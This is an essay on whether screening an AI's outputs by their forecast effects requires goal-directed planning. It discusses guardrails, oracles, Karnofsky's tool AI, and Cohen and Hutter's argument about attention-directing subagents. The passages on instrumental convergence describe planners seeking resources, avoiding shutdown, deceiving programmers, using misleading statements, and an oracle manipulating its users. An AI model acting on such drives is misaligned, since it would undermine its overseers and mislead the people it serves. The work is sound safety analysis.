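# Whether forecasting the consequences of one's own outputs requires dangerous consequentialist planning

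## What it means to constrain an AI by the predicted effects of its outputs

An effect-based constraint on an artificial intelligence (AI) system accepts or rejects the system's outputs according to their predicted consequences. An output is anything the system emits that can affect the world, such as an answer, a message, a piece of code or an action. This kind of constraint is meant to help with AI safety, since nobody can list every harmful output in advance. The simpler alternative is a form-based constraint, which judges an output by its own features, such as its wording or topic.

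Critics of effect-based constraints argue that a system able to forecast effects well enough to screen for them must already carry out the goal-directed search that makes advanced AI dangerous, so the constraint introduces the hazard it is meant to prevent. Defenders reply that forecasting what an output would do is different from choosing outputs or wanting something.

### Checking a notice by its form and by its effects

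Suppose a solvent bank has sold some bonds at a loss, and its managers want to announce the loss before newspapers report it. They have an AI system draft a public notice, but they fear the notice could cause a run. Some depositors would read it and withdraw their money, others would see them queueing and follow, and a bank that could have met its ordinary obligations would run out of cash.

A form check on the draft is easy to build. Compliance staff list banned expressions ("insolvent", "unable to pay") and a program searches each draft for them. A more refined version uses a classifier, a model trained to recognise an alarming tone, instead of the list. Either way, the result depends only on the text, so a draft gets the same result even if a rival bank collapsed the day before.

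A check for banned words can block helpful statements and allow harmful ones. It would block "Insurance covers your deposit even if a bank becomes insolvent," which would probably calm people. But "The bank has ample cash to meet all withdrawals this week" would pass, and at a bad time it could start a bank run, because readers will wonder why the bank brought it up and what happens next week.

An effect check estimates the probability that publishing this notice, today, to these readers, would set off heavy withdrawals, and blocks the notice if that probability is too high. A ban on the word "insolvent" also relies on a forecast of effects, but whoever wrote the ban made that forecast once, for all notices and all days, and turned it into a rule. An effect-based constraint makes a new forecast for each output. It can therefore stop a harmful notice that nobody foresaw, but bad forecasts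 will cause it to make errors.

For an exact version of such a rule one can turn to Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, who attach a guardrail to their proposed "Scientist AI". A guardrail is a component that blocks or returns an output when its forecast harm is too high. Theirs compares two forecasts, the chance of a specified harm H if the system releases the output and the chance of H if it abstains, and it blocks the output when

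log-odds(H, given release) − log-odds(H, given abstention) > α

where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)) and α is a threshold that the designers set. To put invented numbers on the bank: let the forecast chance of a run be 3% if the notice appears and 1% if the bank stays silent. The log-odds are about −3.48 and −4.60, the difference is 1.12, and a guardrail with α = 1 blocks the notice. Now let rumours about the bonds already be circulating, so that silence carries a 5% risk. The same notice, still at 3%, now makes a run less likely, the difference falls to −0.53, and the notice passes. A flat ceiling of 2% would have blocked it in both cases and left the bank worse off in the second, since withholding an output also has effects.

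### Predictors, planners and oracles

The 3% came from a predictor, a system or component that only returns probabilities of events. A predictor may use a world model, which is a learned model of how a situation changes, to estimate what would follow from a given output. In the bank example, the world model would have to cover depositors, journalists and rival banks. A planner uses the same kind of forecast to compare possible outputs, then picks one whose predicted outcome scores well. If asked to protect the bank, a planner might draft two hundred notices and return the one it predicts would keep the most money in the accounts.

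A forecast alone does not show whether it came from predicting or deciding. The philosophy paper *Prediction and Decision* (2026) gives an example from sport. You might predict that you will lose a match, or you might decide to throw it, and in some sense you end up with the same view of your future. The difference is in how you arrived at that view. Telling the two apart in an AI system likewise requires looking at how it produced its output.

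Consequentialist planning means choosing outputs because of the outcomes they are expected to bring about. The term shares an idea with consequentialism in ethics but carries no moral theory. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a system that does X because it forecasts that X leads to a preferred outcome Y. Using the example of an AI that maximizes paperclips, the entry lists three things such a system needs: forecasts of what each available action would lead to, an ordering of the outcomes by preference, and a step that outputs the action with the best forecast. A predictor has the forecasts but not the preference ordering or the step that selects an action.

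Many harmless programs are consequentialist planners. A chess program that searches far ahead in the tree of moves is one, but it plans only about chess. The concern in the Arbital entry is planning that crosses domains, as when a person wins a chess game to win a tournament, then spends the prize money on a rental car to fetch milk. The entry also describes "pseudoconsequentialist" systems. For example, a program that has learned the video game Pong by trial and error may have no model of what moving its paddle will do and may just repeat moves that won before. Training selected those moves for their consequences, so selection by outcome can produce a system that does no planning itself.

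One program can combine forecasting, screening and planning. The algorithm in *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) simulates each candidate action for a fixed number of steps with a forward model, which is a world model that accepts actions as input. It discards every candidate whose simulated future breaks a safety condition at any step, and if none remains, the agent defers. Otherwise, it picks the remaining candidate with the highest predicted goal value. The simulation is prediction, the discarding is an effect-based constraint, and picking the best remaining candidate makes the whole algorithm a planner. If the program instead picked a remaining candidate at random, it would no longer pursue the goal, but predicted outcomes would still determine which actions it could take.

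An oracle is an AI system that affects the world only by answering questions. The term describes the channel through which a system acts, regardless of how it works inside. *The Scientist AI*, an overview from LawZero, the research organisation behind that design, describes agency as depending on three things, each a matter of degree: affordances (the available means of acting), goal-directedness and intelligence. An oracle has few affordances, while a predictor is supposed to have little goal-directedness. Either can be very intelligent, and an oracle may well contain a planner.

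Limiting a system to answering questions therefore does not settle whether it is safe. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, warns that a capable oracle could achieve its goals by persuading or tricking the people who read its answers. The paper still judges oracles strictly safer than AI systems that are free to act. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind treat an oracle that interacts with a persistent world as an agent whose actions are texts. Even if its only goal were to minimise its future prediction errors, it would have an incentive to make the world more predictable and to steer its users towards easier questions. This example gives the oracle a goal that extends over time, however, and it is disputed whether a predictor needs any such goal.

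### Why goal-directed search worries people

The worry is about instrumental goals, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, which a system seeks because they help with almost any final aim. Plans in which the system has more computing power tend to score better on that aim than plans in which it has less, and plans in which somebody switches it off halfway tend to score badly. A strong enough planner will therefore favour acquiring resources and staying switched on, though no designer asked for either. Genewein and colleagues credit this argument, known as instrumental convergence, to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

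Arbital adds deceiving the programmers to the list of such strategies. It also argues that patching a planner may not help, because when one strategy is blocked, the next-best one is often very similar and not blocked. For example, a planner told to keep deposits in the bank may use true but misleading statements if false ones are forbidden. If those are forbidden too, it may publish the notice late on the eve of a public holiday, or find a reason to slow down the withdrawals page. A planner can do all of this without malice if it has a score to maximize and enough options.

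It is less clear how far this applies to real systems than the abstract argument suggests. Bengio and colleagues cite a growing record of deceptive and self-preserving behaviour in existing AI models, but some of that may come from imitating people, who also want to survive. The claim that such drives are nearly universal in goal-directed systems rests on theory. Genewein and colleagues mention proposed remedies, such as designs that leave an agent indifferent to interruption or make it cooperate with correction, but add that turning these largely theoretical results into guarantees for the most advanced models remains an open challenge.

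### The objection in four premises

The objection comes from two older debates. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to people who wanted a superintelligence that would only answer questions. He wrote that even this AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think". In 2012 Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell argued for "tool AI", software that displays plans as Google Maps displays routes and leaves the user to act on them. Yudkowsky responded with *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*.

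Applied to effect-based constraints, the objection runs as follows.

1. Screening outputs by their effects works only if the system forecasts those effects, including people's reactions, accurately.
2. Forecasts that accurate need goal-directed search, because the predictor must choose what to compute and must reproduce the planning of the people it predicts.
3. Letting through only outputs with acceptable forecasts selects outputs by their outcomes.
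4. Search or selection of that strength carries the risks of a goal-directed system.

It would follow that a system that screens its outputs well by their predicted effects carries the risks the screening was meant to remove. This argument is reconstructed from several authors, most of whom were writing about oracles rather than filters.

Premise 1 is the least disputed of the four. A filter whose forecasts ignored how depositors watch one another would approve the notice about "ample cash". Even the defenders accept that the filter depends on good forecasts. Bengio and colleagues prove their safety result relative to what the available data support, and they leave open whether the data contain enough to recognise every relevant hazard. But the word "accurately" in premise 1 leaves open how accurate the forecasts must be. A guardrail has to place an output on the right side of a threshold,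 and it can leave a margin for error, so whether the true risk is 3% or 4% may make no difference. A wide margin causes false alarms, and a filter that blocks every notice needs no forecasts but is useless to the bank. How much accuracy premise 1 requires, and hence how much premise 2 has to explain, depends on how many harmless notices the bank is willing to have blocked.

Premise 2 includes two independent reasons. The first is Yudkowsky's 2008 point that finding a good answer takes a search through possible lines of thought. The second is that the depositors are themselves planners, each working out what the others will do and whether to get to the bank first. Arbital makes the corresponding claim about imitation, that an AI imitating a human who reasons about consequences must represent that reasoning internally.

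*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* gives an early illustration of premise 3. It imagines an "Outcome Pump", a non-sentient device containing a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If the pump is set to "no run on the bank by Friday", the history that survives may be one in which a well-judged notice reassured everybody, or one in which the bank's website failed and nobody could withdraw anything, even though no component of the pump had that failure as a goal. An effect filter is much weaker than the pump, since it can only reject what something else has drafted, but it works on the same principle.

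Premise 4 depends mostly on the words "of that strength". *Dreams of Friendliness* measures the power of an optimization process by how small a target it can hit in a large space of possibilities, and the danger is supposed to grow with that power. A check that rejects one draft in fifty hits an enormous target, while a search that finds the single most effective message among billions hits a tiny one, so it would be strange if both carried the same risk. Premise 4 is plausible for the search but hard to believe for the check, so the objection needs an account of where effective screening falls between them.

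The premises also form two separate arguments. Premises 1, 2 and 4 place the danger in the predictor. Premises 3 and 4 place it in the filter, even if the predictor does no planning. Showing that a predictor need not plan therefore answers only the first argument. A defender must also refute premise 3 or, alternatively, refute premise 4, since both arguments depend on it.

### A strong and a weak reading

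Premise 2 can mean two things, and people on both sides switch between them without saying so. On the strong reading, an accurate predictor that does not plan is logically impossible. On the weak reading, such a predictor is possible in principle, but any predictor that people could actually train would plan.

The strong reading is a claim about logic, so a single coherent counterexample refutes it. One counterexample is a table with a row for every notice the bank could publish on every possible day, and the correct probability of a run beside each. Looking up a row would give a perfect forecast without comparing outputs or preferring any outcome. The counterexample holds even though nobody could build the table and whoever filled it in might have done a good deal of planning. Genewein and colleagues also accept that high cognitive ability without agency is theoretically possible.

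The table does not count against the weak reading, which is the one careful critics have mostly defended. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that full consequentialism is "not logically necessary" for a general predictor. It argues that training rewards general ability only insofar as that ability serves the objective, so a system that gains new abilities, including the ability to influence what it predicts, will most naturally use them for the objective too. The post presents this as a default assumption and acknowledges doubts about it. One commenter objected that a partly developed planner would sometimes sacrifice accuracy to influence the world and score worse as a result, so training would eliminate it.

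The dispute is about what particular training methods produce, and the answer may vary by method and be a matter of degree. For example, the bank's predictor could plan which group of depositors to simulate first, and follow that plan efficiently, without having any plan for what the depositors should do.

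## Forecasting an effect and choosing an output as separate computations

The lookup table refutes the strong reading, but nobody could build one, so it is a poor guide to real programs. A better test is a program that both forecasts and chooses, because removing the choosing would show whether the forecasting still works. Holden Karnofsky sketched such a program while arguing for tool AI. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay critical of tool AI, traces the idea of tool AI to his 2011 discussions with the investor Jaan Tallinn.

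### Karnofsky's loop

In the part of his critique reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky argues that Google Maps has no "utility" that it tries to maximize, although one could fit a utility function to its behaviour, as one could to any behaviour. His sketch of a much more general "Google Maps AGI" (artificial general intelligence) does contain a utility function, which it builds afresh from each request. *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* quotes the pseudocode in full. In plainer notation it runs:

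```
goal = interpret(the user's request)
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = goal(outcome)
    if score is the highest so far:
        remember this action and its score
report(the remembered action)
```

The first line of Karnofsky's program turns the request into a scoring rule, using a component he assumed would be about as good as a person at understanding what a speaker wants. The program then goes through a fixed list of possible actions. For each one, it calls the prediction function, which takes the action and a fixed body of data, larger than any human could process, and returns an outcome. Karnofsky pictured this function as human predictive ability running on better hardware. The program scores the outcome and stores the action if it scores higher than every earlier one. At the end of the list, it reports the highest-scoring action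 through an interface. Like Google Maps, the interface breaks the action into parts and displays forecasts for different times and assumptions.

The prediction function takes the action and the data as inputs, but not the goal. If a user asked for a panic at the bank instead of calm, every forecast would stay the same and only the selected notice would change. If the goal, the score and the comparison were deleted, the remaining program would be a predictor that could still estimate what a given notice would do. A guardrail needs that predictor and a threshold, but it doesn't need to record the best notice so far.

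The full program, however, is a planner that leaves the user only the task of carrying out the action. Karnofsky was therefore defending an oracle that contains a planner, so an objection to his tool AI does not necessarily apply to a program that only predicts.

Yudkowsky replied that the hard parts of the pseudocode are four "magical" components, meaning only that nobody has said how they work: one that understands what the user wants, a world model that foresees consequences, a planning element that finds a good action without trying every action, and a function that explains the result to the user. He too lists the world model and the planning element separately.

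Explaining consequences to a user can involve choosing outputs by their outcomes, even though it sounds passive. A programmer who tried to formalise "describe the consequences to the user" might write something like "choose the explanation that brings the user's beliefs closest to reality". Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which an oracle does harm through its report alone. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the oracle answers that death is near and unavoidable. In despair, the patient takes their own life, which removes the disease at no cost.

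A guardrail mostly avoids this problem because its predictor reports a number and has no wording to choose. But it shares another difficulty that Yudkowsky raised. If an oracle proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein folds as predicted. The bank's managers may also be unable to check a forecast of 3%.

### What the Rubik's Cube shows

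Yudkowsky also objected to the loop over every possible action, because real route planners do not work that way. He would start with A* search, which uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which partial routes to extend. If that was too slow, he would try weighted A*, which may miss the best route but guarantees one whose cost is within a known factor of the lowest. The route the user sees then depends on details of the search, even if the program can compute the exact cost of every route it examines.

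Yudkowsky's main illustration was the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can work out exactly what a given sequence of turns does to a cube, but finding the shortest solution is much harder because nobody has a perfect measure of how many moves separate two positions. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that solves every position in at most 20. He concluded that a system that improved on human solutions would have to do original computer science and write its own code.

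Yudkowsky used the cube to show how much work Karnofsky had hidden in the planning element, but the example also supports separating forecasting from planning, because all of that work is in the search. Forecasting the result of 20 turns takes 20 simple updates to a record of the cube. A search for a solution faces 18 × 15¹⁹, or about 4 × 10²³, sequences of 20 turns in which no face turns twice in a row. If forecasting the result of a sequence already included a search for good sequences, a perfect forecaster of the cube would also find the shortest solutions, and the mathematicians would not have needed 30 years of work.

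The cube is easy to predict, however, because it follows a few fixed, well-known rules. Forecasting a bank run may be harder than drafting the notice, because depositors react to what they expect other depositors to do. The cube example therefore shows that forecasting does not always include a search over outputs, but it leaves open whether forecasts about people need some other kind of search.

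### Three different probabilities

"The probability that this notice works" can mean several things, and a system may have learned one of them when its users need another. Three quantities matter here:

- P(outcome given output) is how often the outcome occurs in cases where the output occurs.
- P(outcome given do(output)) is how likely the outcome is if someone steps in and produces the output, whatever would otherwise have happened. The "do" marks an intervention.
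- P(output) is how likely the output is to appear at all.

Some invented figures show how far apart the first two can be. Suppose one bank in ten is in trouble. Troubled banks publish a reassuring notice 60% of the time, and sound banks 5% of the time. The notice cuts the risk of a run from 40% to 30% at a troubled bank and from 2% to 1% at a sound one. The predictor has all these figures but has not seen the bank's books.

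| Risk of a run | Notice | No notice |
|---|---|---|
| Given what banks happened to do | 17.6% | 3.7% |
| Given do(notice) or do(no notice) | 3.9% | 5.8% |

In the top row, the notice looks dangerous because about 57% of the banks that publish one are in trouble, which puts the risk among them at 0.57 × 30% + 0.43 × 1%, or roughly 17.6%. An intervention does not change which banks are in trouble, so the risk under do(notice) is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1%, or 3.9%, which is lower than the 5.8% risk of staying silent. With its threshold at 1, the log-odds guardrail of Bengio and colleagues would block the notice on the top-row figures and allow it on the bottom-row figures.

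A guardrail needs the bottom row, but a predictor that has only learned which events occur together will supply the top row. The term "do(notice)" also needs a precise definition, because it could mean that the system hands over a draft, which managers may still edit or discard, or that the bank publishes the notice. If depositors can read the forecast, it may also change what they do.

This check doesn't use P(output), since someone has already written the notice. Some philosophers think it has no place in deciding what to do either. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues from bets. Suppose you can choose red or white wine, and you prefer red. You would pay up to a dollar for a bet that pays a dollar if you choose red, because you can choose red and collect. If your probabilities are your betting rates, you are already certain of choosing red, and there is nothing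 left to decide. Levi accepts that a deliberating agent could have probabilities for its own options without contradiction, but he considers them useless to it. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, replies that some bets affect the outcome being bet on. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but a million-dollar bet on it would keep him awake. He adds that a rational agent may doubt its own rationality, and that on Brian Skyrms's account deliberation largely consists of revising these very probabilities. Katia Vavova answers in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) that Hájek overlooked the best argument for the other side. The dispute is only about agents predicting their own choices. Both Levi and Hájek accept that an onlooker can assign probabilities to someone else's choices, so both positions allow a separate predictor to forecast what a planner will do.

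### How cheaply a predictor becomes a planner

P(output) matters when someone reasons backwards from an outcome they want to the output that probably came before it. Suppose a predictor has learned how banks write and how depositors respond. It predicts one of three drafts: a bare announcement of the loss, a detailed notice that explains the bank's cash position, or a false statement that the government has guaranteed every deposit. The table gives each draft's base rate, meaning its probability before anyone mentions an outcome, and the chance that depositors stay calm if the bank publishes it.

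| Draft | Base rate | Chance of calm | Product | Probability given calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare announcement | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.140 | 44.6% |
| Detailed notice | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 39.8% |
| False guarantee | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.049 | 15.6% |

The products add up to 0.314, which is the overall chance of calm. Bayes' rule divides each product by that total:

P(draft given calm) = P(draft) × P(calm given draft) / P(calm)

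A user now asks the predictor which notice the bank published, given that depositors stayed calm. The probability of the false guarantee rises from 5% to about 16%, although nobody gave the predictor a goal and every probability in the table is accurate. If the bank draws its notice at random from the new probabilities and publishes it, the chance of calm rises from 31% to 44%. The procedure is therefore a weak planner, although the only addition to the predictor was a condition in the question.

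With the same forecasts, Karnofsky's loop would pick the false guarantee every time and reach a 98% chance of calm. Conditioning, by contrast, can multiply a draft's probability by at most 1 / P(calm), which is about 3.2 here. This limit is higher when the requested outcome is rarer. Asking what preceded a one-in-a-million outcome can make a draft up to a million times more likely, and repeated screening can strengthen the selection further. A draft that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever outcome the user requests.

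Conditioning on a desired outcome can also produce bad plans. If the predictor has learned only correlations, conditioning on calm will favour a notice about holiday opening hours, because banks publish those in quiet weeks. Publishing one during a panic would do nothing. Planning well by this method requires interventional probabilities, meaning the probability of each outcome if a given notice were published. A guardrail needs the same probabilities, so improving its forecasts also makes the predictor more useful for planning.

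Forecasting an effect and choosing an output are still logically distinct, since the predictor was not a planner until somebody asked it to work backward from calm as the desired outcome. But designers cannot keep them separate through the predictor's code alone. They also have to control which questions people and other programs can put to it, and what happens to the answers.

### Red cars and blue cars

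In an online conversation in September 2021, AI researcher Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about, among other things, how close a predictor is to a planner. Ngo suggested that systems trained mainly to predict the world would by default lack much of the machinery that people use to pursue goals. He pointed out that humans evolved by having to survive and compete, while a neural network can learn to answer questions without doing either. He took GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as some evidence, because it could do a range of reasoning tasks but was still not very "agentic".

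Yudkowsky replied by analogy that it is very hard to build a system that drives red cars well but is nowhere near being able to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. Training on red cars produces the ability to drive blue cars "whether you like it or not". A system might never drive a blue car and still need only a small change to do so. He suspected that gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by small corrections, would likewise find general problem-solving patterns that would work for dangerous goals as well as for the intended task.

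He held the weak reading rather than the strong one. When asked, in effect, whether the link was necessary, he answered that one could "in principle" build a red-car driver that was totally incapable of driving blue cars, but that the first one training found would probably drive both. He also corrected Ngo for writing that an AI able to solve very difficult tasks "will need" a general search, since very little is necessary across all possible designs.

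How well the analogy fits depends on how many outputs a planner would have to consider and how good its shortcuts are. Someone who can drive a red car can already drive a blue one, because colour makes no difference to driving. A predictor would still need a preference between outcomes and a way of finding good candidates. Both are trivial to add in the bank example, where there are only three drafts. With 4 × 10²³ sequences of turns, perfect prediction is not nearly enough to make a good planner, because checking the sequences one by one would take far too long.

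Ngo's example of a part that only predicts was the visual cortex, the brain region that processes what the eyes see. Yudkowsky largely agreed. A cat as a whole searches for movements that will catch the mouse, but its visual cortex, he said, plausibly has "the epistemic nature rather than the planning nature". He added that to the extent that the visual cortex does not get adjusted when the cat fails to catch a mouse, it is not part of the loop that makes the cat goal-directed. He also remarked that no animal consists only of a visual cortex. This test of whether a part belongs to the loop is useful for AI because it depends on what feedback a component receives in training, which designers can control, and not on how clever the component is.

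The two disagreed more sharply about a planner that only considers hypothetical situations. Ngo thought a system that works out what plan would succeed in a described situation was different from an agent trying to achieve something in its own situation. Yudkowsky granted that the first system was coherent and might be somewhat less dangerous. But he said it was "only one line of outer shell command away" from being the dangerous kind, because someone could give it a description of the real world without changing anything inside it. The red and blue cars fit this case well, because only the input differs. A predictor isn't necessarily as close to being dangerous, since Ngo's hypothetical system was already searching for plans.

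Nate Soares, who moderated the conversation, restated a related point of Yudkowsky's as "The consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition". A plan that would reliably force events towards some result is dangerous wherever it came from, because it must include ways of dealing with obstacles. A forecast of 3% contains no such instructions, but the notice the bank then publishes might if a planner wrote it.

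Ngo's evidence from GPT-3 is now old, and the field has moved towards combining prediction and action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that advances in video generation and "world-action models" have blurred the boundaries between predicting the world, simulating interactions and generating actions. Some of the models it covers predict future observations and actions together. Engineers can evidently build both abilities into one network, and find it useful to do so. This counts in favour of Yudkowsky's view that the two are closely related, but it is weak evidence about predictors that nobody trained to act, because the builders of these systems wanted agents.

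### Agents need world models, but the converse does not follow

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. It does not prove that a system with a predictive model must also pursue goals.

Their environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent sees the current state, can get from any state to any other, and faces probabilities that do not change over time. Its policy is the rule that picks an action given a goal and the history so far. Goals can be chains of sub-goals, and n is the length of the longest chain on which the agent is competent. Competence means that for every goal up to that length, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any policy could have. Now let P be the true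 probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. From the agent's policy alone, one can compute an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

When P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.10 for a flawless agent on chains of 51 sub-goals (n = 51). If the agent is only half as successful as the best possible one, the bound rises to 0.14. With the same success rate on chains of 5,001 sub-goals, the bound is about 0.014, so even a mediocre agent must have an accurate model if it pursues goals with this many steps.

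The proof works by offering the agent choices between incompatible goals. For example, suppose a lever sometimes opens a door. The agent must show by its first move whether it will pursue "the door opens on at most k of the next n pulls" or "it opens on more than k". A competent agent picks the likelier goal, so the value of k at which it switches reveals how often it expects the lever to work. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the models recovered from them still had low average error, and the error shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

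The theorem assumes that the agent observes everything relevant and follows a policy without randomness. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), addresses both restrictions. The theorem also does not cover agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy can contain no information about the environment's probabilities, so some agents need no world model.

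The result shows that agents contain world models. The objection to effect-based constraints needs the converse, that accurate forecasting requires planning. This doesn't follow, just as the fact that every car contains an engine doesn't make every engine a car. Richens and colleagues describe passive oracles as "essentially world models" and list them among proposals for avoiding agents altogether. They also warn that their proof shows only that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

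They describe model, goal and policy as a triangle in which any two determine or at least constrain the third. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from a model and a policy. The new theorem derives the model from a policy and its goals. A model alone determines neither a goal nor a policy.

The paper's discussion gives critics some support, since it points out that an accurate world model can yield good policies for any well-defined objective, without further data or contact with the environment. This is the bank example on a larger scale, and it is a reason to keep a good predictor away from anyone who would plan with it. But planning is still a separate step. A full model of the test environment is a table of 2,000 probabilities, one for each combination of 20 states, 5 actions and 20 possible next states, and the table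 doesn't rank any state above another. To get behaviour from it, someone has to add a goal and a procedure for picking actions, as Karnofsky's loop does.

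## Whether a predictor must search for what to think about

A model of a bank's depositors, unlike a table of 2,000 probabilities, is too large to read from top to bottom. A predictor with one minute to forecast a bank run could simulate the pensioners or the corporate treasurers, or reread accounts of earlier runs. It can't do everything, and if it chooses badly, its forecast will be bad. Critics base the first half of premise 2 on this constraint, arguing that a predictor that has to choose what to compute already contains something that picks actions for their results.

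In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence that answers questions would have to plan how to acquire knowledge, condense its sensor data, pick one answer out of all possible responses, and improve its own source code. He thought people overlook this because answering feels effortless. Someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" doesn't notice wanting anything, but the answer depended on a watch they had bought and skills they had learned as an infant. He didn't mind if people quibbled about the word "goal", as long as they accepted that a strong pressure towards good answers has to exist somewhere.

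This does not yet explain why aiming at a correct answer would be dangerous. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, fill in the missing steps before attacking them. Their paper concerns imitation learners, which are systems trained to do what a person would do, and it sets the argument out in five steps:

1. Imitating people means predicting what they would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about where to direct attention and what to think.
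3. Those decisions must serve a goal, namely an accurate prediction.
4. Most goals are best achieved by first gaining complete control over humanity, if possible, and then devoting all available resources to the goal.
5. The component that directs attention will recognise this and do it.

For the bank, step 1 becomes the claim that screening a notice means predicting what depositors would do. The other steps stay the same.

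Cohen and Hutter dispute steps 4 and 5, but step 3 is also doubtful. A choice can serve a goal even if nothing in the system represents that goal, as with the Pong program whose training kept the paddle movements that won. A predictor could learn a fixed habit of simulating the treasurers first whenever deposits are large, without comparing that with any alternative. Habits may fail on unfamiliar problems, where thinking well requires comparing lines of enquiry. So step 3 is more convincing for a system doing original research than for one screening routine notices.

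### Model N and Model M

Cohen and Hutter call the component that directs attention the "subagent". They point out that step 4 is most plausible for long-term goals, while making one accurate prediction is a short-term goal. Their main reply is that a subagent would try to take control of humanity only if it had a model in which its choices could affect humanity. They argue that it would settle on a simpler model in which its choices can't.

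In the simpler model, Model N, a choice affects only the computation that follows it, until the prediction comes out. If the predictor simulates the treasurers first, that changes only what is in the computer's memory and how accurate the forecast will be. In Model M, the same choice is an event inside a computer on Earth, and it could affect the people and machines around that computer.

Both models include the outside world, since a predictor needs information about people to forecast what they do, but only Model M includes a path from the subagent's choices to that world. Cohen and Hutter argue that experience never favours including this path, because engineers build computers to carry out their programs without disturbing anything else. A strange enough computation might push the hardware outside its specifications and affect its surroundings. But until that happens for the first time,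 a subagent that accepts Model N has no reason to look for such effects.

Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M is more complex than a model of Earth alone, even though the predictor must model Earth anyway and Earth contains the computer it runs on. They give two reasons. First, a model of Earth includes the choices the subagent actually makes, but to compare options, the subagent must also predict what would follow from choices it doesn't make. To do that, it must find the state of one particular computer in its model of Earth and overwrite it with the option under consideration. Second, the physics inside a model never determines where the model's inputs enter or where its outputs are read. Specifying these connections makes the model more complex.

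The preference for simpler models, known as Occam's razor, can be put in numbers. Suppose Model M takes k more bits to write down than Model N. A standard way of favouring simplicity halves a model's starting weight for each extra bit, which gives

odds of M against N = 2⁻ᵏ × (probability of the data under M / probability of the data under N)

If both models predict the subagent's experience equally well, the fraction is always 1, so the odds never change. With k = 20, they stay at about one in a million.

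A planner might act on a one-in-a-million chance if the possible gain were large enough. Here the gain is small, because the subagent can get at most a perfect score on one forecast. This protection fails if the subagent's goal covers all future forecasts, or if it can rewrite its own code, as Yudkowsky's oracle does, so that its current choices affect later computations.

Cohen and Hutter also argue that training pushes an imitator away from gaining total control over humanity, because no human has ever done so and an imitator that did would be a very poor imitation. This argument does not carry over to a predictor of effects like the bank's. If it forecast a bank run with certainty and then somehow caused one, its forecast would be perfect. Model N therefore matters more for the bank's predictor than for an imitator.

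### A predictor that has seen its own effects

Suppose the bank's AI system has drafted notices for years, and its predictor trains on records of what depositors did after each one. Cohen and Hutter call Model M complex partly because the subagent has never observed its actions affecting the outside world. This predictor has thousands of examples of its own system's outputs affecting the outside world.

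Those examples concern notices, but the subagent chooses what to compute and does not publish notices. The records may show that a run followed a notice about "ample cash", but not whether the predictor simulated the pensioners or the treasurers first. The notice would have had the same effect if a press officer had written it. This is consistent with Cohen and Hutter's claim, which is only that the subagent's choices have no visible outside effect before the computation that follows is complete. Depositors react after that.

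The distinction between internal choices and released outputs helps, but it doesn't settle the question. Cohen and Hutter also assume that nothing after the prediction matters to the subagent's goal. That is true of an imitator, because the human action it must match is already in the data. But a forecast of a run by Friday is scored on Friday, so its accuracy depends on later events. Model N still works if those events would have been the same whatever the predictor computed, which depends on how the designers train the predictor.

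Model N is safe if it is trained only on old records. The predictor "forecasts" whether a run happened years ago, nobody acts on the answer, and no choice of what to simulate can change the record. Both models fit the data equally well, even when the records describe the system's own notices.

Live training is different. Say the bank publishes each forecast along with the notice and later scores the forecast against what happened. An attention choice now affects the forecast, and the forecast affects depositors. Among otherwise identical notices, let a run follow 5% of the time when the published forecast was alarming and 1% of the time when it was reassuring, with half the forecasts of each kind. Model N has no path from the forecast to the depositors, so the best it can do is to expect a run 3% of the time in both cases. The average evidence for Model M from each notice is

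½ D(5%, 3%) + ½ D(1%, 3%) ≈ 0.011 bits

where D(p, q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) measures how much worse a forecast of q does than the true probability p. At that rate, a 20-bit handicap is gone after about 1,850 notices.

The handicap is probably smaller than 20 bits in this case, too. A predictor of effects already has a place in its world model for do(notice), so it already includes most of the changes that accounted for Model M's extra bits. A subagent that directs attention well also models how its choices change the forecast. To get Model M, it only has to add the link from the forecast to what people do with it. If that takes five bits, live training offsets the handicap in about 460 notices, and even a predictor trained only on old records gives Model M odds of 1 to 32.

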